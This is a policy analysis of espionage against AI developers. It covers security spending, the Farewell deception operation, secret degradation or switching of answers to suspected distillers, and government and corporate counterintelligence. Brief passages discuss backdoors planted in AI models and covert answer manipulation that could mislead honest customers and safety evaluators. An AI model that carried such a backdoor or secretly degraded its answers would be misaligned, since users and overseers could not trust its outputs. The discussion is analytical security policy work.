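The security priorities that suit a developer may not suit its country. Suppose the theft of its weights would do 100 units of harm, with 20 falling on the company as lost sales and the rest on national security. If tighter storage prevents 5 units of that harm, it saves the company only 1, while stricter control of meetings may still save it 5.4. A sensible company would then choose the meeting controls, but a sensible government would want tighter storage as well. This is the main argument for governments to pay for part of a developer's security or to require it by law.

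A defence ministry that only uses a model loses little if someone steals a copy, except that an enemy could study the copy for weaknesses. It has much more to fear from the model failing on the first day of a war, so it should spend on testing, fallback systems and people who can do the job when the model can't. The chance that an enemy will attempt sabotage also changes with events. A backdoor in a logistics system might be a remote worry until troops gather on the border, so the ministry should revise its ranking of threats much more often than every three years.

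A country that buys foreign models has to consider its supplier's government as well as its enemies. It could run an open model on its own computers, which would keep its officials' prompts at home but wouldn't remove a slant or a backdoor. It could also put important questions to both an American and a Chinese model and compare the answers. That would help it spot a slant, but it would reveal its questions to companies in both countries. A country that fears influence more than spying might accept this, but it would be a bad choice for a trade negotiation, where the questions themselves are secret.

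### Letting the thief take flawed goods

ODNI's definition of counterintelligence includes deceiving and exploiting spies as well as keeping them out. Operations that deceive or exploit spies are sometimes called "active measures", although the KGB used the same phrase for its disinformation campaigns.

A defender who finds a spy can arrest him, watch him to learn what his handlers want, persuade him to change sides, or let him steal false material. The House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025), a collection of comments in favour of counterintelligence reform, quotes an argument from The Hill that an arrest can be "a failure of operational imagination" when other options exist. It also quotes Sam Faddis, a former CIA officer, who liked the idea but doubted that the FBI or the CIA was still good enough to run such operations.

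The most famous example began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's department for stealing technology, started passing documents to French intelligence. The French gave him the code name Farewell. His documents, about 4,000 in all, named many of the department's officers abroad and showed which Western technologies the Soviet Union had stolen and which it still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July.

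Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that he had proposed letting the KGB obtain some items on the shopping list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. According to Weiss, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the KGB would then also distrust the genuine material it had stolen.

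There is little evidence for the more dramatic story usually told about Farewell, that software doctored by the CIA caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, who had also served on the council's staff, told it in *At the Abyss* (2004). Weiss mentioned the turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, said after Reed's book came out that there had been a blast that year but that bad construction had caused it. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, looked for other evidence and found the claim unconvincing.

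Even without the explosion, the Farewell case is reasonable evidence that such a deception is possible, though that evidence comes mostly from a man describing his own idea. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm the deception did. The list may have been more useful than the sabotage, since it also helped Western governments expel Soviet officers. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

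An AI developer could try something similar by planting a document that describes a training method that works well in small experiments but fails in a large run. A thief encouraged by small tests might then waste tens of millions of dollars on a large one. Crude errors wouldn't work, because a capable laboratory would find them within days. But the developer's own engineers might believe the document too. To prevent that, the developer would have to tell some of them that it was false, and any of those engineers could be the spy.

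### Should a company deceive distillers?

The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 recommends a milder form of deception against distillation. According to Help Net Security's report on the advisory, providers that suspect distillation can vary their answers, show less detailed reasoning, or reach the correct answer by different routes. They can also send a suspect's questions to a weaker model without disclosing the switch. Once a provider has confirmed that the distillation is malicious, it can secretly alter its answers.

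This resembles Farewell. A developer can read the distillers' questions, so it has something like the KGB's shopping list and knows which abilities they are trying to copy. But Weiss wanted the KGB to get turbines that would break, while most of the measures in the advisory leave the answer true and only make it less useful for training.

That is sensible, partly because distillers can check what they receive. They can run the code, check the arithmetic, or ask the same question from several accounts and compare the results. With thousands of accounts, this takes little effort. They would discard a wrong answer to a mathematical problem but might well keep a correct one with thin reasoning, and their model would learn less from it.

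Secretly switching a suspected distiller to a weaker model has advantages over closing his account. A distiller who loses his account knows the provider has caught him and opens another, but he may keep paying for a weaker model's poor training material for weeks. The drawback is that an honest customer switched by mistake may blame himself for the worse answers, whereas he would notice a closed account and could complain.

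The number of honest customers harmed would depend mainly on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, the number Anthropic counted in its accusation, and its detection system catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags one honest account in 200. It would flag about 21,600 distillers and 50,000 honest customers, so 70 per cent of the people secretly receiving worse answers would be honest customers. To reduce that share to 10 per cent, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one honest account in 4,000.

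Some of the advisory's warning signs, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit, are likely to cause false alarms. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight would show both signs, and a hospital with night shifts might too. If the weaker model then missed a security flaw or misread a drug interaction, the error would harm a customer who had paid for the better model.

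The weaker version could also mislead researchers who test models. A government institute that unknowingly tested it might report that a model couldn't help with a dangerous task when the real one could. The advisory recommends telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. Providers would need a reliable list of these researchers and evaluators, because distillers would have good reason to pose as them.

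Adding random noise to every answer would avoid singling anyone out, but it makes the model less accurate for everybody just to stop a small share of accounts. A fairer rule would allow open measures, such as slower service and identity checks, on suspicion alone, and secret measures only after a person has reviewed the case. This would let some distillers continue for longer, and a provider losing a great deal to them might not accept the delay.

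It would be wrong for providers to deliberately give harmful answers even to confirmed distillers, because other people use the models trained on those answers. Several of the accused companies publish their weights for anyone to download. If an American provider taught a distiller's model to write insecure code, the flaws could end up in software at a clinic in Nairobi or a start-up in Ohio, and a foreign service could exploit them as easily as an American one.

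## How are governments and AI companies responding?

Private companies own most of the American AI secrets that foreign intelligence services want, but many of the powers needed to catch a spy belong to the government. A company can read its own logs and search its own offices, but it can't tap a suspect's phone, demand his bank records or ask an allied intelligence service about him.

### Who does what in the United States

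The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, investigating suspected spies and warning companies about particular threats. After Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel wrote that the bureau saw protecting American "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI) as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", The Free Press Journal reported. The FBI doesn't publish how many agents work with AI companies, so outsiders can't tell what the priority means in practice.

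The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly called the AI Security Center. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to develop partnerships through the centre with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence on threats, help to vet staff, join companies in mock attacks on their AI systems and improve the security of data centres. Companies can refuse the help, and the memorandum sets no minimum security standard for those that do.

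Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose district includes Silicon Valley, said in May that trade-secret theft and economic espionage by foreign adversaries were among his top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). Prosecution may deter other thieves, but it usually comes after the loss, and it requires evidence that the government is willing to show in court.

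A newer body, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, coordinates policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, in October, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. It didn't set up a separate committee for counterintelligence, though the law enforcement committee could cover it.

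### The end of the strike force

In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Information held by one agency can be more useful when combined with another's. For example, the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, may know that a foreign company has been trying to buy restricted chips, while prosecutors may know that one of the company's founders is under investigation for theft.

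The New York Times reported on December 2, 2026 that the Trump administration had disbanded the strike force. According to IANS, the newspaper wrote in a subheading that the administration "showed little interest".

That seems too harsh a judgement of the whole government, given the June memorandum and Missakian's priorities. The Justice Department had also created a Super Intelligence Task Force in October. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, describes its six tasks, which include organising AI cases across the department, preventing investigations from interfering with each other and recommending priorities. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have seats on the task force.

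But the task force isn't a direct replacement. Its founding memo covers the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, whereas the strike force concentrated on states that acquire technology illegally. The task force also advises on laws to promote AI "without burdensome regulation". All its members come from the Justice Department, so it doesn't restore the link with the Commerce Department. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, has a section on a counterintelligence office at Commerce, which might restore part of that link.

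US cyber defence has also been unsettled. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, who coordinated cybersecurity policy, and senators questioned the nominee to lead CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, about proposed cuts to its budget and staff. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

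### What Congress heard in July

On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that counterintelligence had not kept up with the threat to AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, blamed the long campaign against terrorism after 2001, which he said had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

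Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, said many American states were also poorly prepared for Chinese spying. According to IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn*, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the committee that the technology was advancing faster than government institutions could adapt. He added that private companies were driving most of its development, which left the government less able to understand it.

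The witnesses had served under presidents of both parties, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But the published accounts give no figures for staff, caseloads or missed warnings, and former security officials rarely support cutting funding for their old field. The best concrete evidence for their view is a comparison with quantum computing. Defense One notes that recent executive orders gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks in protecting quantum research from spies. For AI, the White House has told agencies to help but has not created a similar counterintelligence framework.

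### What companies do

AI companies have responded partly by hiring counterintelligence specialists. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, reported in CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*. OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. These counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, and part of the rise may reflect the companies' rapid growth.

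Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, The Straits Times reports. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost $16.5 million a year, less than the budget of two OC4 operations on RAND's scale.

The senior recruits include Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA who sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA who advises Anthropic. Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

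Much of the daily work is advising executives. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, helps them recognise that a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may have been arranged. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI agent, told Fortune that spies seldom begin by asking for company secrets, and that a relationship that develops unusually fast is a warning sign. He said that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

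Companies also control who can go where. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps other employees out of the building where its Superintelligence Lab works, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff developing the o1 model also had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared areas.

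Companies that worry about eavesdropping also sweep their meeting rooms, because an authorised person could leave a recorder in a locked room. Technicians scan for radio signals, but this finds only devices that are transmitting. To find a recorder that stores sound for someone to collect later, they may have to search by hand or use equipment that detects electronic components. A sweep every Friday will also miss a device that someone installs on Monday and removes on Thursday.

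When a company suspects an employee, cutting off all his access at once protects its files but alerts him. He may then destroy evidence or leave the country. The company can instead remove his access in stages, starting with the most valuable systems and giving a routine explanation such as a software update. Meanwhile, investigators can watch what he does and whom he contacts. OpenAI said it had coordinated Alfozan's dismissal with federal investigators to avoid interfering with their work. Nine days passed between the discovery of the recorder and his arrest, though the company hasn't said what access he had during that time.

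AI companies have to start vetting people before hiring them. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure existing employees.

Security teams have the least control over executives, who know the most. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter, said that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, estimated that 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

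### What a company can't do alone

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has a source in a developer's research department. Telling the company could reveal that the NSA can read the service's messages, especially if the source hears the warning. So the agency might say only that the research department should be careful, which is too vague to act on. Security staff with government clearances can receive more detail, but the government decides who gets a clearance and what they see.

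Nvidia's board recently depended on the government in this way. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after reports of his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, the board unanimously reinstated him 11 days later, citing guidance from senior levels of the US government that his return posed no risk to national security. The directors could review his emails and expenses, but they could not check what American intelligence knew about her.

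Private employers also can't vet people as thoroughly as a government does. A 1988 American law bars most of them from using lie detectors on staff or applicants, and civil rights law forbids them to reject someone over their national origin, with narrow exceptions for jobs that require a clearance. Companies can check references and criminal records, but they can't ask the CIA about an applicant's contacts with foreign intelligence officers.

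The June memorandum offers help with vetting, which could fill part of this gap. But an engineer could then lose a job over secret information that he can't see or correct. A workable scheme would need some form of appeal, as the government's own clearance system has.

Sharing intelligence is a less controversial proposal. The experts who rated projects for *AI Security Priorities* considered it about as important as deterrence. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that efforts against distillation should focus on measures that also help against other threats. Her examples were sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. She warned that some defences against distillation could make American companies less competitive or take resources from more important work.

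Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to go further and designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. The American Prospect, in a critical article, points out that this would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more access to the intelligence that federal agencies produce. The companies would then know more about who is targeting them, but would also have closer ties to agencies that buy their products and may one day have to investigate them.

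### Should foreign-born staff face closer checks?

Linwei Ding came from China, and Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, is a Saudi citizen. Cases like these have led to calls for more scrutiny of foreign employees. Mint reports that Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic control of AI, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, including a company's projects and partners. The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion piece, recommends that national laboratories and universities use AI to vet foreign researchers, because there are too many to screen by traditional methods.

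The best argument for closer checks is that a government can pressure even a loyal engineer by threatening parents who live in its territory. It can't make the same threat against a colleague whose whole family lives in the United States.

But American AI depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Mahmood (2026), who wants Congress to do more against Chinese theft of AI, lists talent among China's main weaknesses. If he is right, American employers who drove Chinese researchers home would be helping China overcome one of those weaknesses.

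Nationality is also a poor way to find a spy. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them born abroad, and five employees, four of them born abroad, secretly work for foreign services. A foreign-born employee is then six times as likely to be a spy as a native-born one. But 1,996 of the 2,000 are loyal, and checking only the foreign-born employees would miss the native-born spy. If only 300 employees have access to the weights or the results of unreleased models, the company could check all 300 more thoroughly, wherever they were born.

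Checks by nationality could also discourage reports from the employees best placed to warn the company. An engineer whose parents have had a visit from state security probably won't tell her employer if she expects to lose her job. The company can address the danger more directly by asking everyone with sensitive access about foreign pressure and promising to help those who report it.

### The record of the China Initiative

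From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran a large programme aimed at one country, the China Initiative, to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

The department never published a full list of cases, so the best count comes from journalists. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, partly because some were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them, and some cases were still open. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets.

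The programme had successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. His conviction is much stronger proof of a state's involvement than any public case about AI.

Its weakest cases were against academics accused of hiding Chinese ties from universities or funding agencies. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge later acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese links and of tax offences. Prosecutors didn't charge any of the three with spying.

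Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said that he had found no evidence that bias had driven its cases, but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. That perception affected researchers. When Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22, 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true figure could be lower.

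The programme set out to catch spies, but it also pursued people for incomplete forms, because an undisclosed contract is much easier to prove than espionage. An AI company's vetting team could make the same mistake if it has to show results.

### The Netherlands and Britain

ASML is the best Dutch example of a company that has built its own defences against espionage. It has set up an Intelligence Fusion Centre, and in 2024 it hired Sebastian Reyn, a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence. It has also advertised for an intelligence officer in Taiwan, where its largest customer makes Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing information about chip-making to Russia.

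In Britain, the government advises companies through the National Protective Security Authority, which it created in 2023 as part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. The authority bases its advice on what MI5 sees, and its free guidance for technology start-ups covers investors, suppliers, staff and foreign travel. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, gave a similar message at Stanford University in October 2023, where he appeared with his counterparts from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

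The two arrangements suit different companies. ASML can afford its own intelligence staff, who know its machines and suppliers better than any civil servant could. A start-up with 40 employees and one valuable training technique can't, so free advice from MI5 may be the only expert help it gets. But a small company can ignore that advice, and it has many other things to worry about. A frontier developer would be sensible to hire its own intelligence staff, as ASML does, and also get warnings from the state, as British companies do.

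Britain also screens some foreign researchers itself. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, people from many countries need government clearance before they can study or research certain sensitive subjects. The scheme discriminates by nationality, since citizens of the European Union and the United States are among those exempt. But officials make the decisions, and they can consult secret intelligence, which universities can't.

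### Which aims receive the least effort?

Most of this work is aimed at theft, with less for the other four aims.

| Aim | What governments do | What companies do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Investigate, prosecute, offer the NSA's help | Restrict access, vet staff, close false accounts | Help is voluntary |
| Insight | Investigate, warn about recruiters | Control meeting rooms and advise staff | Executives |
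| Collection from users | Ban some foreign AI products from official devices | Protect stored conversations | Private users and small organisations |
| Sabotage | Develop tests for national security systems | Check training data and limit what agents can do | Civilian systems |
| Influence | Very little in the United States | Filter propaganda out of training data and searches | No clear owner |

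Defences against theft also give some protection against espionage, and public warnings help too. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that Chinese military intelligence was posing as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn, according to The American Conservative. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea that China was a spy threat to the alliance.

Sabotage gets more attention in the armed forces than elsewhere. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on, and orders standard methods for testing such systems. The White House gave no similar order for hospitals or electricity companies that use the same models.

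Influence through AI systems receives the least attention. The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI that embeds ideological bias. This could cover a foreign slant in the agencies' own systems, but it does not protect the public. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. France still has VIGINUM, the agency that exposed the Pravda network.

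Some American politicians worry about foreign influence on AI, but often in a different sense. In June 2026 Senator Cotton's office (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate what he called a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was trying to turn Americans against new data centres. An investigation into this alleged effort to sway public opinion wouldn't reveal whether a foreign service had changed what a chatbot tells its users.
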